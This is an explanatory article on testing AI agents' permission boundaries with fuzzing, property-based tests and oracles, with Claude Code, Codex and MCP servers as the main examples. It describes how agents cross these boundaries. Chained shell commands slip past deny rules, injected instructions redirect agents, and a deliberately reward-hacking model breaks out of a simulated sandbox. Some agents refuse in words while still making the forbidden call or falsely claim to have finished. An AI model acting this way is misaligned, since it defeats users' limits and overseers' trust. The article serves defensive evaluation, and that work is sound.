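# Testing AI agents' permission boundaries with fuzzing and property-based methods

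## Agent permissions and the testing methods applied to them

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. It might read a file, edit it, run a command, and use the result to choose the next step. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions on a computer and enforces many of the limits on those actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit software and run commands on a developer's machine, are two of the best-documented examples.

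Permission rules, tool scopes and sandboxes together form an agent's permission boundary. Permission rules allow a tool call, deny it or send it to a person for approval. A tool's scope is the set of resources and operations that its designer intends it to reach, such as one folder or one account. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what running code can reach. A breach is an action that takes effect even though the stated boundary forbids it.

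In manual red-teaming, people look for breaches by probing a system as an attacker would. Software engineers also use a method that long predates language models, in which one program generates the inputs, sometimes millions of them, and another checks each run.

The running example is a small agent that works on a single project folder. It may edit files and run commands in a version-control system such as Git, which records successive versions of a project. It may not delete files, and it has no network access. Switching a Git project to an older version routinely removes files that the older version lacks, so a permitted command can delete files even though the policy forbids it.

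### One tool call, from model to tool

Suppose the agent has corrected a line of code and now needs to record the change in Git. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the shell tool (which runs typed commands) and gives the command as its argument. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop around such a request. The harness assembles instructions, project files, history and tool definitions for the model to read, and the model plans an action. The harness then authorises the request and either executes it or routes it elsewhere. The result becomes part of the context for the next turn.

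Permission rules apply at authorisation, before anything has run. The sandbox applies during execution, when the operating system blocks a file or network operation that the running command attempts. Tool scope is harder to place, because it can be enforced in the tool's own code, in a server behind the tool or in the credential the tool uses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a case where the credential limits the scope. In the web version of Claude Code, the Git program inside the sandbox holds only a restricted credential. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the real access token only after checking that the agent is sending changes to the one configured branch. Even if the permission rules allowed every upload command, the agent could not alter another branch by that route.

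Many tools come from outside the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the exchange. The harness requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. When the model selects a tool, the harness sends the name and arguments to the server and passes the result back to the model. The specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. If the arguments are invalid, the server reports the error in a form that lets the model correct them and retry, so the model may well follow a rejected call with others.

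Input schemas are weak limits. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, points out that a schema validates the text of an input, not the location it leads to. A file path can appear to be inside the project folder but lead elsewhere on the disk once the operating system follows its links, so the slides have the program resolve the path to its real location before comparing anything.

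Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a harness can use the mark to decide whether to ask the user for approval. A March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls these marks hints because an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

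### Claude Code: deny, then ask, then allow

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, however specific the other rules are, so a broad deny rule blocks a command even if an allow rule names it exactly. When a user denies a whole tool by name, Claude Code removes it from the model's context. Users can also write hooks, small programs that inspect a call before Claude Code checks the rules. A hook can deny a call, but Anthropic notes that deny and ask rules still apply to calls a hook approves.

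Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent runtime with the same three kinds of rule, but checked in the order deny, allow, ask. Under a policy that allows all Git commands and asks before any upload, Claude Code will ask before a Git upload, while Docker's runtime will run it without a prompt because the allow rule matches first. An evaluator who moves a policy from one product to the other without checking the rule order will be testing a different boundary.

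A rule on shell commands matches the text of the command. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts, requires permission for each part, and applies a deny rule if any part matches. It does not recognise every way of starting the same program, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a command is not a security boundary around the program. The rules for file tools also cover some shell commands. UT Austin's slides list an ordinary file-printing command as one that a rule against reading a file cannot stop. Anthropic's documentation now says that such rules cover common commands of that sort, though not a script that opens the file itself. The disagreement probably reflects a change between versions, which is a good reason for evaluators to record the exact version they tested.

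Claude Code has a sandbox beneath its permission rules, but it is off by default. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files, fetching web pages and searching the web follow permission rules instead. A sandbox setting that forbids reading a file therefore does not stop the file-reading tool, and a list of permitted internet domains does not restrict the web-fetching tool. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. To isolate everything together, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. It does not consider the shell sandbox sufficient for fully unattended runs.

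With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking the user. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may request a retry outside it, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. In the running example, a plain allow rule on Git commands could therefore give them the network access that the policy withholds, so the example needs Anthropic's setting that turns off such retries.

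### Codex: what it can do and when it must ask

Codex instead splits the boundary into two settings, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the sandbox modes as read-only, workspace-write (editing and routine commands inside the project) and danger-full-access. The approval policies are untrusted, which asks before any command outside a trusted set; on-request, which asks when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox; and never, which doesn't ask. A user can combine never with a restrictive sandbox, and the sandbox's limits still apply.

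The operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands that Codex starts, including Git, inherit the sandbox's restrictions and have no network access by default. Codex handles calls to MCP tools differently. It always requires approval for a tool that the server labels as destructive, so this safeguard depends on the server's own description of the tool.

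Neither product has a single switch for the running example's policy. It has to be put together from several controls:

| Limit in the running example | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Edit files in one folder | Path rules for the file tools; sandbox write limits for shell commands | Workspace-write mode |
| Run version-control commands | Allow rule, with retries outside the sandbox turned off | Commands run in the sandbox; writing to Git's own records needs approval |
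| Delete no files | Deny rules on deletion commands | No matching file permission |
| No network access | Sandbox with no approved domains; deny rules on the web tools | Off by default for commands; web search has its own setting |

By default, Codex makes the hidden folder where Git keeps its records read-only, so an agent "allowed to run version control" can look at the history but must ask before adding to it. For Codex's newer permission profiles, still in beta, OpenAI's *Permissions* defines write access to include creating, renaming and deleting files, so someone who wants to allow edits but not deletions needs another mechanism. In both products, an agent limited to "one folder" can also write to temporary folders by default.

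### How much the products vary

In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Plaskett (2026) reviewed the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as they stood in May 2026. Claude Code's command-line version had no sandbox by default and relied on its permission rules, while Cursor's desktop version on macOS had one enabled by default. The setup also varied within Anthropic's desktop application, where one part ran its work in a virtual machine and another appeared to share the command-line tool's code.

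Plaskett attributes the spread of sandboxes to prompt fatigue. People who face many approval requests begin to approve them without reading, and a sandbox lets routine actions run without a prompt. But every agent he examined also had an escalation path that let users run actions outside the sandbox, and he identifies that path as a target for future research. He also found the network defaults inconsistent. Cursor could contact a list of trusted hosts without a prompt, including some where anyone can upload content. His review covers only part of the permission boundary because it excludes MCP servers and plugins and focuses more on unwanted command execution than on data theft.

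Zhu and colleagues studied more systems in less depth, checking 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, including network isolation, path restriction and lists of permitted or forbidden commands. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 combinations and absent in 83. They could not settle the other 112, and the gaps in evidence were larger for closed-source products. About half of the confirmed mechanisms were opt-in. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration and version tested, which a product name such as "Claude Code" or "Codex" does not identify on its own.

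### Attempting a forbidden action and being stopped

Permission boundaries matter partly because models can't be relied on to attempt only what their users want. The main reason is indirect prompt injection, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). An attacker plants instructions in content that the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, without needing direct access to the system. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they built for the purpose. Models are still vulnerable. According to Model Context Protocol's post on annotations, they follow instructions in content without reliably distinguishing the user's from an attacker's. The post adds that the danger depends on the whole session, so a tool that searches e-mail poses a different risk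 once the same agent can also send data out.

An evaluator therefore has to check both whether the model attempts a forbidden action and whether enforcement stops it, though tests often conflate the two. A breach occurs only when a forbidden attempt succeeds. Whether the model makes the attempt depends on the model and everything it has read, while enforcement depends on the harness, the tools and the operating system. Plaskett holds that if a model emits a dangerous tool call, the harness has to prevent the harm.

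Published counts can mislead readers who don't distinguish attempts to cross a boundary from successful crossings. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments for computer-using agents, counts executed operations that match one of four detectors: use of the external network, access to protected paths, inspection of installed reference programs, and attempts to gain higher privileges. It counts an operation whether it succeeds, fails or is blocked. GLM-5.3 had the highest rate in every category, and GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest rate for network attempts but the lowest for protected paths. These rates describe how the models behave, but *RecreationWorld* states that they do not establish that any agent got past a boundary.

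*Permission Denied* (2026) counts the operations that a policy blocked. Under its strict policy, 675 of 2,051 trials recorded at least one denial. Network denials occurred in 500 trials and averaged 10.5 per affected trial, compared with 1.4 for privilege denials. Much of the total therefore comes from the same agents trying again. Five tasks accounted for half the denials, so the total depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator chose. The count also excludes breaches, the forbidden actions that the policy failed to block.

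Zhu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. They kept one model, GLM-5.2, turned security settings on and off across six harnesses, and checked whether each attack had taken effect. Skipping approval prompts raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6%. Network isolation cut it from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also reduced completed legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points. Because the model stayed the same, differences this large are hard to attribute to how well it behaved.

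An evaluator can also leave the model out, sending tool calls directly to the harness and checking which ones it permits. In the running example, the evaluator would submit deletion requests that a well-behaved model might never produce. A cautious model's clean record shows little about whether the harness enforces permissions, because the model may never have attempted anything forbidden. The record is also no longer good evidence once someone swaps the model or plants an instruction in a project file.

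### The testing methods

All the methods below come from ordinary software testing. Most suit a permission checker better than a model, because a checker should return the same result every time it receives the same call, while a model's output may vary.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated or altered inputs and watching for failures. To fuzz an image viewer, a tester takes some valid pictures, called seeds, damages them at random in thousands of ways, opens each damaged copy and notes which ones crash the viewer. The name comes from a 1988 class project in which Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin had his students feed random characters to Unix programs. At least a quarter of the programs they tried crashed or hung.

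Purely random damage tends to exercise the same few lines of code, because the viewer rejects most broken files immediately. Greybox fuzzing uses partial information about what each run did inside the program. If an altered picture makes the viewer run its colour-table code for the first time, the fuzzer keeps that picture as a new seed and makes variants of it. Repeating this can get the fuzzer to code that random damage alone would almost never reach. Michał Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop, released in November 2013, made the approach common.

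Some programs accept only inputs with a strict form, so they reject most of what even guided mutation produces. Grammar-based generation instead builds inputs from rules that describe the valid form. A simple grammar for a pocket calculator needs only two rules: an expression is a number, or it is two expressions joined by an operator. Applying these rules repeatedly produces an unlimited number of expressions that the calculator will accept, including many that nobody would think to type. Paul Purdom published a sentence generator for testing parsers in 1972, and since 2011 the program Csmith has applied the idea on a far larger scale, generating random but valid C programs to expose errors in compilers. A tool's input schema can supply part of such a grammar because it describes which arguments are valid, but it doesn't specify which of them are permitted.

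In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input, and a program then generates inputs to look for a counterexample. For a function that reverses lists, one rule is that applying it twice returns the original list. When the tool finds a list that breaks the rule, it usually tries shorter and simpler versions, so the tester might get a failing list of two items instead of two hundred. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell. The method overlaps with fuzzing, and the two communities borrow from each other, but in practice a property-based test differs by starting from an explicit statement of correct behaviour.

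Each of these methods needs an oracle, a check that decides whether a run was a failure. William Howden introduced the term into software testing in 1978. For a square-root function, the oracle can simply square the answer and compare it with the input. Classic fuzzing uses crashes as its oracle, and these are easy to detect. Permission breaches are harder to detect because a command that deletes a forbidden file finishes normally and reports success, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss the breach. An oracle for permission boundaries has to compare what happened with what the policy allows, which may well take more effort than generating the inputs.

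Coverage measures how much of a program, policy or behaviour the tests have exercised. Joan Miller and Clifford Maloney described an early form in 1963. If a function checks whether a date is valid, for example, tests that use only dates from 2023 never run the lines that deal with leap years, and a coverage report will show those lines as untouched. Running a line does not prove it correct, since a test might reach the leap-year code with a year that hides the error. For an agent, an evaluator can count lines of the permission checker, rules in the policy or kinds of action the agent takes. A test suite that runs most of the checker's lines may still exercise very few kinds of action.

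## Deciding what counts as a breach

Suppose the agent in the running example writes a file to the computer's temporary folder. The policy confines the agent to one project folder, but Claude Code and Codex both permit such writes by default. Whether the write is a breach depends on whether the evaluator is testing the policy or the product's defaults. Closer monitoring won't settle that, so someone has to write down the boundary before the tests start.

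In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They suggest asking what a tester could cite to defend each oracle's verdict. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reached verdicts without a specification. That lets testers check undocumented code, but leaves them little to cite when somebody disputes a result. Some oracles instead treat the program's current behaviour as correct. These catch later changes but miss existing faults, so they would pass a permission checker that has always let a forbidden command through.

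### Where a boundary can come from

An evaluator can start with the permission policy, but the rules in a settings file may not do what their author meant. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts a rule that denies its file-writing tool access to a particular folder but never checks writes against it, so the user has to write an edit rule instead. *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) explains that, until early September, the program also discarded file rules whose paths contained parentheses, which left some folders writable that should have been read-only. An evaluator who treats the rules actually in force as the boundary will miss both problems. It is safer to state the policy's purpose in a plain sentence, such as "the agent may edit only this folder", and to treat the rules as one attempt to enforce it.

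A policy often names a tool without specifying what the tool should be able to access, so an evaluator has to take the limit from the tool's documentation. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a screenshot tool on an MCP server called mobile-mcp. Version 0.0.48 wrote the file to an output path outside the intended directory, which version 0.0.49 refuses. Few users would think to write a rule about screenshots, so the intended directory is probably the only boundary an evaluator will have.

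A boundary can also come from the task. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its current job requires. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access agent defences leave open, derives this limit from existing benchmarks, which already specify which tools a task requires and how to tell whether the agent reached the goal. Ajar applies a fixed rule to that information and labels a call "deny" if its effect falls outside the task's scope. The benchmark's own checks can confirm a label in only two situations, so Ajar records for every test whether the benchmark confirmed the label or it rests on the rule alone. Anyone investigating a failed test needs that record because the label may be wrong.

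Most real tasks can be done correctly in more than one way, which makes least privilege hard to define. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares an agent's calls with a plan for the user's task. No plan anticipates every tool call or its order, so the audit also flags legitimate calls, and many of these false alarms were harmless lookups. The researchers manually sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with hand-written checks, and exempted the 44 that only read the user's own data. They kept auditing the tool that fetches web pages, since a web address can carry data out. They argue that an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. That works for a policy about leaks, but the exemption would hide breaches of a policy that forbids reading a particular file.

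### MiniScope: computing least privilege

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judgement about least privilege with a calculation. The system covers agents that act on online accounts such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. These services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, each of which permits a fixed list of the service's methods, such as reading or deleting a message.

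MiniScope takes these lists from the services' public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If scope B permits every method that scope A permits and at least one more, MiniScope places A below B and treats B as more sensitive. The scopes' names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the general scope for reading events sits below the scopes for reading public events and the user's own events because it permits fewer methods, even though its name suggests broader access.

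For each user request, the agent submits a list of the calls it plans to make. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits, then finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every planned call, for the user to grant. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a higher total, because a broad scope needed for one call may already cover another. This can happen in Google Calendar because 24 of its 37 methods are available through more than one path in the hierarchy.

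The user approves or refuses the result, and MiniScope blocks any call outside the approved scopes. The researchers call the system secure if, at every step, the permissions granted so far authorise every call that a service executed, so calls that MiniScope rejects do not count against it. An evaluator could similarly define a breach as a call that a service executed but the permissions granted by that point did not authorise.

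To test the solver, the researchers generated synthetic requests for ten real services and asked five language models to choose the minimum scopes for the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open-weight models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. The proprietary models mostly erred by choosing more permission than the plan needed. On tasks that spanned several services, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen 3's permitted 2.19 times as many. Errors were more common for services with deep hierarchies and for longer plans. All five models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

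The solver also found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, which required access to 32 methods, but it requested access to 50, including methods that modify and delete mail. If the connector deleted a message, that would be a breach under a boundary based on its documentation, but not under one based on its credential.

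MiniScope increased running time by 1% to 6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Its main weakness as a source of boundaries is that it finds the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, which may differ from the user's task. In one of the researchers' examples, an e-mail tells the agent to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver then includes permission to delete, and the deletion goes ahead unless the user refuses. The boundary is also coarse. A scope that lets the agent send Slack messages usually lets it message anyone in the workspace, so a message to the wrong person stays within bounds. A local folder has no OAuth scopes, so someone would first have to define a hierarchy for the one in the running example.

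### The dispute over Claude Code's deny rules

Even a boundary that the user has written down can be disputed. *The Receipt Was Lying* (Rowan, 2026), an essay from March 2026, describes a failure in Claude Code's deny rules that involved no attacker. It is written in the voice of the AI agent concerned, whose operator, John, had reported the problem to Anthropic, so it is one side's account.

In the essay's example, a user had denied the Git command that deletes untracked files. The agent wrote a single line of shell code that fetched updates, merged them and ran the denied command. Claude Code compared only the start of the line with the deny rules, found no match and ran the whole line. John's report included a proposed fix and 34 tests. Rowan also cites GitHub issue 31523, which another user had filed two weeks earlier about the same fault with allow rules.

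Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". In the reply that Rowan quotes, the company called deny rules "a convenience mechanism to constrain well-intentioned agent actions" and not a barrier against adversarial commands. It added that anyone who needs a hard boundary should enforce it through the operating system or a sandbox.

Rowan objects that the report described a well-intentioned agent. Agents routinely chain commands to save steps, so the rule failed at the job Anthropic said it was for. A Cursor user reported the same problem in a forum thread titled *Chained commands (&&) bypass yolo mode "denylist"*. The user had denied a command that clears build caches, but the agent kept running it by chaining it after a change of directory. Rebuilding took 15 minutes for each platform.

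The advice to rely on the sandbox doesn't fully answer the objection either. The agent was allowed to write to the folder containing the files, and sandbox limits on writing generally don't distinguish editing from deleting. Rowan concedes that operating-system controls are more robust than deny rules and mostly blames the documentation for not mentioning the limitation.

Users had some reason to expect deny rules to act as a barrier. NIST's National Vulnerability Database lists an earlier flaw that let Claude Code read a denied file through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Anthropic patched it as a vulnerability, although GitHub rated its severity low, at 2.3. In April 2026 Anthropic listed under "Security" a change that made deny rules match commands launched through wrapper programs such as sudo. Plaskett quotes Anthropic documentation that recommends deny rules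 for actions that must never run. The University of Vermont's *claude code permissions sandboxing* calls a deny rule set by an administrator "absolute", but it means that users cannot override the rule, not that the rule catches every form of a command.

The fault that Rowan described should no longer occur, because Claude Code now checks every part of a compound command. According to Anthropic, this includes parts nested inside a loop or another command. Theory Delta's *Claude Code deny rules do not enforce across MCP tools* (2026), an unsigned list of open and closed issues, records a related fault in the allow rules as fixed. But Anthropic's warning that a deny rule on a command is not a security boundary still applies.

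Stricter matching can block ordinary commands. On September 2, Anthropic extended its rules against reading files to more of the arguments in shell commands, including some in compound commands. Ishikawa recounts that Anthropic withdrew the change the next day because a rule protecting folders called "build" had blocked a common command for building a project. The checker had apparently treated the word "build" as a path.

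An evaluator can avoid most of this argument by judging separately whether an action breached the user's policy and whether it was a vulnerability. The deletion in Rowan's example breached the user's stated policy, since the policy forbade it and it took effect. Whether it was also a vulnerability depends on what the vendor has committed to enforcing. Plaskett found that question hard to answer for coding agents generally. If a report merges the two verdicts, the vendor can respond that the product is working as designed.

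### What each kind of oracle can see

Once the boundary is written down, the evaluator needs some way to detect that an agent has crossed it. The main options have different blind spots:

| Oracle | What it can see | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching files, processes and connections | Writes, program launches and network traffic as they happen | Events on machines or channels that nobody is monitoring | Harmless side effects, such as temporary files |
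| Checking the final state | Lasting changes to files or databases | Reads, leaks and changes that the agent later undid | Changes that other programs made |
| Planted canary data | A marked secret turning up where it should not | Breaches that never touch the secret; altered copies of it | Little, if the only way to the secret crosses the boundary |
| Checking whether a bad input was rejected | The checker's decision | Effects that happen despite the rejection | Accepted inputs that turn out to be harmless |
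| A model as judge | Whether an action fits instructions in ordinary language | Effects that the transcript does not show | Legitimate steps that the judge did not expect |

Watching the system directly can reveal a breach that a tool's own report may leave out. When mobile-mcp wrote its screenshot outside the intended directory, the result it returned to the agent didn't show this, but an inspection of the file system found the file. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* also shows why finding a weakness isn't enough. The study's analysis tool identified an actual effect in nine of the 25 vulnerabilities that agents could reach, so counting every reachable vulnerability as a breach would have produced a total almost three times as high.

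*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) used a simple form of the same check. The researchers asked three coding agents to write a marker file outside their workspace by several routes, then looked for the file. With permission checks bypassed, only the file tool in Google's Gemini CLI checked the path. In less permissive modes, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt blocked the write. In a separate test, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a running task when the process was still alive, so an oracle based on the harness's messages would have missed the failure.

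Checking for a rejection is easy because the evaluator needs only the checker's answer, but a rejection message doesn't prove that the call didn't run. Theory Delta describes a Claude Code issue, since closed as fixed, in which a hook's message that it had blocked a call appeared alongside the completed output.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the stated limits of an assignment when crossing them would help them reach the goal. Each task contains a canary, a secret string called a flag that an agent can obtain only by a forbidden action. An automatic check looked for the flag in the agent's submitted answer. A model that judged the full runs found 331 violations that this check had missed. In 46 of them, the flag had appeared in a tool's output, but the agent never submitted it.

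Searching every tool output for the flag would therefore have identified 46 of the 331 with near certainty. In the other 285, or 86%, the agent crossed the boundary without finding the flag, so the judge's reading is the only evidence. The judge had independently flagged all 46 confirmed cases, which suggests that it misses few violations of that kind, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms. Less capable agents also committed hidden violations. Trinity-large-thinking, which seldom completed a forbidden task, crossed the boundary without finding the flag in 16 of its 180 runs.

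A judge is most useful when the limit depends on meaning. In one case from *ScopeJudge* (2026), an agent testing a help-desk system is allowed to read tickets but not change who owns them. It proposes a call to an internal page that reassigns a ticket. The system openly lists the page, so a list of permitted addresses might well include it. A judge given the instructions should refuse the call. The judge rules before the call runs, so its verdict concerns whether the call is authorised and can't establish that anything took effect.

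Transcripts can also mislead a judge that reads them afterwards. Zhu and colleagues point out in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* that an agent may refuse a request in words while making the forbidden call, or claim to have finished work when the system's state shows otherwise. They base their verdicts on recorded events, changed files and databases, and what the receiving end of a connection got. They use the transcript only to interpret how the run unfolded, and they keep the checks outside the agent's workspace.

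Some systems add a judge only to reduce false alarms. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, a second model, GPT-5.2, reviews the calls that the audit has flagged and can clear those it finds necessary to the task. It isn't given tool outputs, where injected instructions usually arrive. Because it reviews only flagged calls, it can't catch a breach that the audit missed.

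The general error rate of these oracles is hard to establish. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers most often judge an oracle by its resemblance to a known one, and less often by planting faults and counting how many it catches. They also separate how an oracle reaches a verdict from the grounds for trusting it. A model judge given a written policy can base its verdict on that policy, whereas one asked whether an action looks dangerous can rely only on its training.

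### Turning the folder rule into a check

In the running example, "may edit only this folder" is ambiguous in several ways. "Edit" might or might not include creating and renaming files. If "this folder" means any path that begins with the folder's name, permission to edit "project" also covers a neighbouring folder called "project-old". And a path that appears to be inside the folder can lead outside it through a link.

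In a form that a program can check, the rule is that whenever a process started by the agent creates, changes or renames a file, the file's resolved path at that moment must lie within the resolved project folder or a listed exception. "Resolved" means that the operating system has followed every link and every step up to a parent folder. For a rename, both the old and the new path must qualify. The exceptions would cover the temporary folders and the harness's own logs. The evaluator has to list them before the run to avoid disputes over each one afterwards.

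Anthropic uses similar logic for links in Claude Code's file tools. An allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the resolved path match it, while a deny rule applies if either does. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. Anthropic's changelog also lists a setting, available since October 30, that makes three file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. The setting does not cover files that a Git command writes, so the evaluator's check must also follow shell processes.

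The ban on deleting files must be stated separately, and the result depends on which oracle checks it. Many editing programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one, so a monitor that counts every replaced file as a deletion will flag ordinary edits. Comparing the folder before and after the run avoids this problem but misses a file that the agent deleted and then restored from Git.

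Tools that run code produce a different false alarm. For most tools, executing text supplied as an argument is a serious fault, so a general-purpose security check may report any such execution. Suppose the policy also gives the agent a tool that is documented as running Python scripts in the project. The evaluator sends it a script that creates a marker file in the project folder. A new process starts, the marker appears, and the check reports that the tool has executed code from its argument. This is not a breach, because the tool is meant to run code and the policy allows it.

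The statement about resolved paths avoids the mistake because it depends on where the file ended up, and the marker is inside the folder. If the script had written the marker to the user's home folder instead, that would be a breach under the same statement, even though the tool had done what its documentation describes.

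## Setting up a test environment that is realistic and contained

To check resolved file paths, an evaluator needs a file system, a harness that executes tool calls, and something that produces the calls. Any of these can be a stand-in. Stand-ins are usually safer and use fewer resources, but a test that uses one can't reveal a breach that depends on the part it replaces.

### Emulated tools and scripted models

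In emulation, the agent's model writes its tool calls as usual, but a second language model replaces the tools. It reads each call and makes up a plausible result, so no files change and no e-mail goes out. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early example and used GPT-4 as the emulator. An evaluator could test an agent on a banking tool using only a description of the tool, without building it or involving a bank.

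Emulating tools is a reasonable way to learn what a model attempts, but it can't expose faults in a tool's code or in a sandbox because no tool code runs. For example, an emulator working from the description of mobile-mcp's screenshot tool would probably not have reproduced the misplaced file.

Evaluators still use emulation for behaviour that is too dangerous to try for real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. Another language model then simulated every tool call while the trained model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems.

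Another weakness of simulation is that a model may recognize it and behave differently as a result. When Anthropic recreated one of the real incidents described below, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

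Testers can also replace the model with a mock, which has the same interface but returns answers written in advance, so the agent receives the same instructions every time. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) adapt this technique from ordinary software engineering in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. They object that most agent tests judge only the final behaviour, which a person or another model must assess and which doesn't show which component failed. Their tests record a trace of each turn, with an entry for every significant operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a use of memory. Assertions compare the trace with the expected behaviour, and any mismatch fails the test. Developers can run the tests automatically after each change to the code.

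In the running example, the mock could request a deletion and, after a refusal, request it again in a different form. The evaluator would get the same two calls in every run without paying for a model. Using a mock tests more of the harness than sending it calls directly, because the loop around the model runs too. But a mock makes only the calls someone scripted. The trace shows only what the agent's software recorded, so the evaluator still has to check that the file still exists.

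Kohl and colleagues expect structural tests to cut costs by catching faults earlier and allowing reuse. They base this partly on studies of conventional software, one of which reported a 40% reduction in automation costs. They also cite a review that found few publications with exact figures for such benefits, so the size of the saving for agents is uncertain.

### GrantBox: real tools with real privileges

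The most realistic option is to run the real model with real tools in isolation. Zhang, Fu and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) that benchmarks such as AgentDojo rely on simplified tools written for the test, which lack the critical privileges of a cloud account or a production database. Their system, GrantBox, runs ten existing MCP servers with 122 tools for tasks such as managing cloud infrastructure, email, files and Git projects.

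The servers run inside a container, an isolated environment that the evaluator can reset or rebuild after a harmful run. A manager outside the container installs each server, monitors it and restarts it if it fails. GrantBox also logs the requests that servers send to outside services, including the authorisation steps and parameters, so the evaluator has evidence beyond the agent's own account.

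A language model writes the test requests. For an ordinary request, GrantBox picks two to five servers at random, and the model discards combinations that couldn't support a coherent task. The model then writes the request and lists the tools it should need. Malicious requests use at most two servers and come with a plausible reason. The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones to inject into them.

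They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3 on 500 combinations in each of two modes. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose each tool after seeing the previous result, compared with 79.05% when it wrote a full plan first. Planning first lowered the attack success rate for three of the models but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-v3, from 85.8% to 87.8%. The models were more likely to ask for confirmation before destroying data than before tampering with a workspace, for instance by mislabelling unfinished tasks.

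These rates are for older models with no added defences. The agents already had the privileges that the attacks misused, so most of the successful attacks would count as breaches only if the user's task defined the permission boundary.

Real tools are expensive to support. Many of GrantBox's servers still need a live service, and one of the Alibaba servers needs real cloud infrastructure. Resetting the container won't restore a deleted cloud machine or recall an e-mail. Zhang and colleagues plan to simulate these servers' responses, which would reduce the expense but bring back the blind spots of emulation.

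Leaving out the services also hides failures. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) fuzzed the tools of open-source MCP servers directly, without an agent choosing the calls. Of the 482 servers prepared, only 273 returned at least one successful call. The others needed credentials or supporting services that the test lacked, or crashed on starting. On one server, only one of 123 tools ever succeeded, because the rest failed at login. A clean result for those 122 tools shows very little about what they would do for a logged-in user.

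Isolation can hide a breach. If the evaluator puts the agent from the running example in a container with no network access, a command that gets past the product's network block will still fail at the container's boundary, and the test will show no breach. The evaluator therefore has to log connection attempts at that boundary and determine which layer blocked each one.

### Tests that damage their own host

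Four servers affected the evaluation machine during ToFu's runs. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another followed a path out of the notes folder, or vault, that it should have stayed within. A third ended terminal sessions that it did not own, and the fourth started processes without limit. The servers were ordinary programs that had received unusual arguments, and no language model was choosing their actions.

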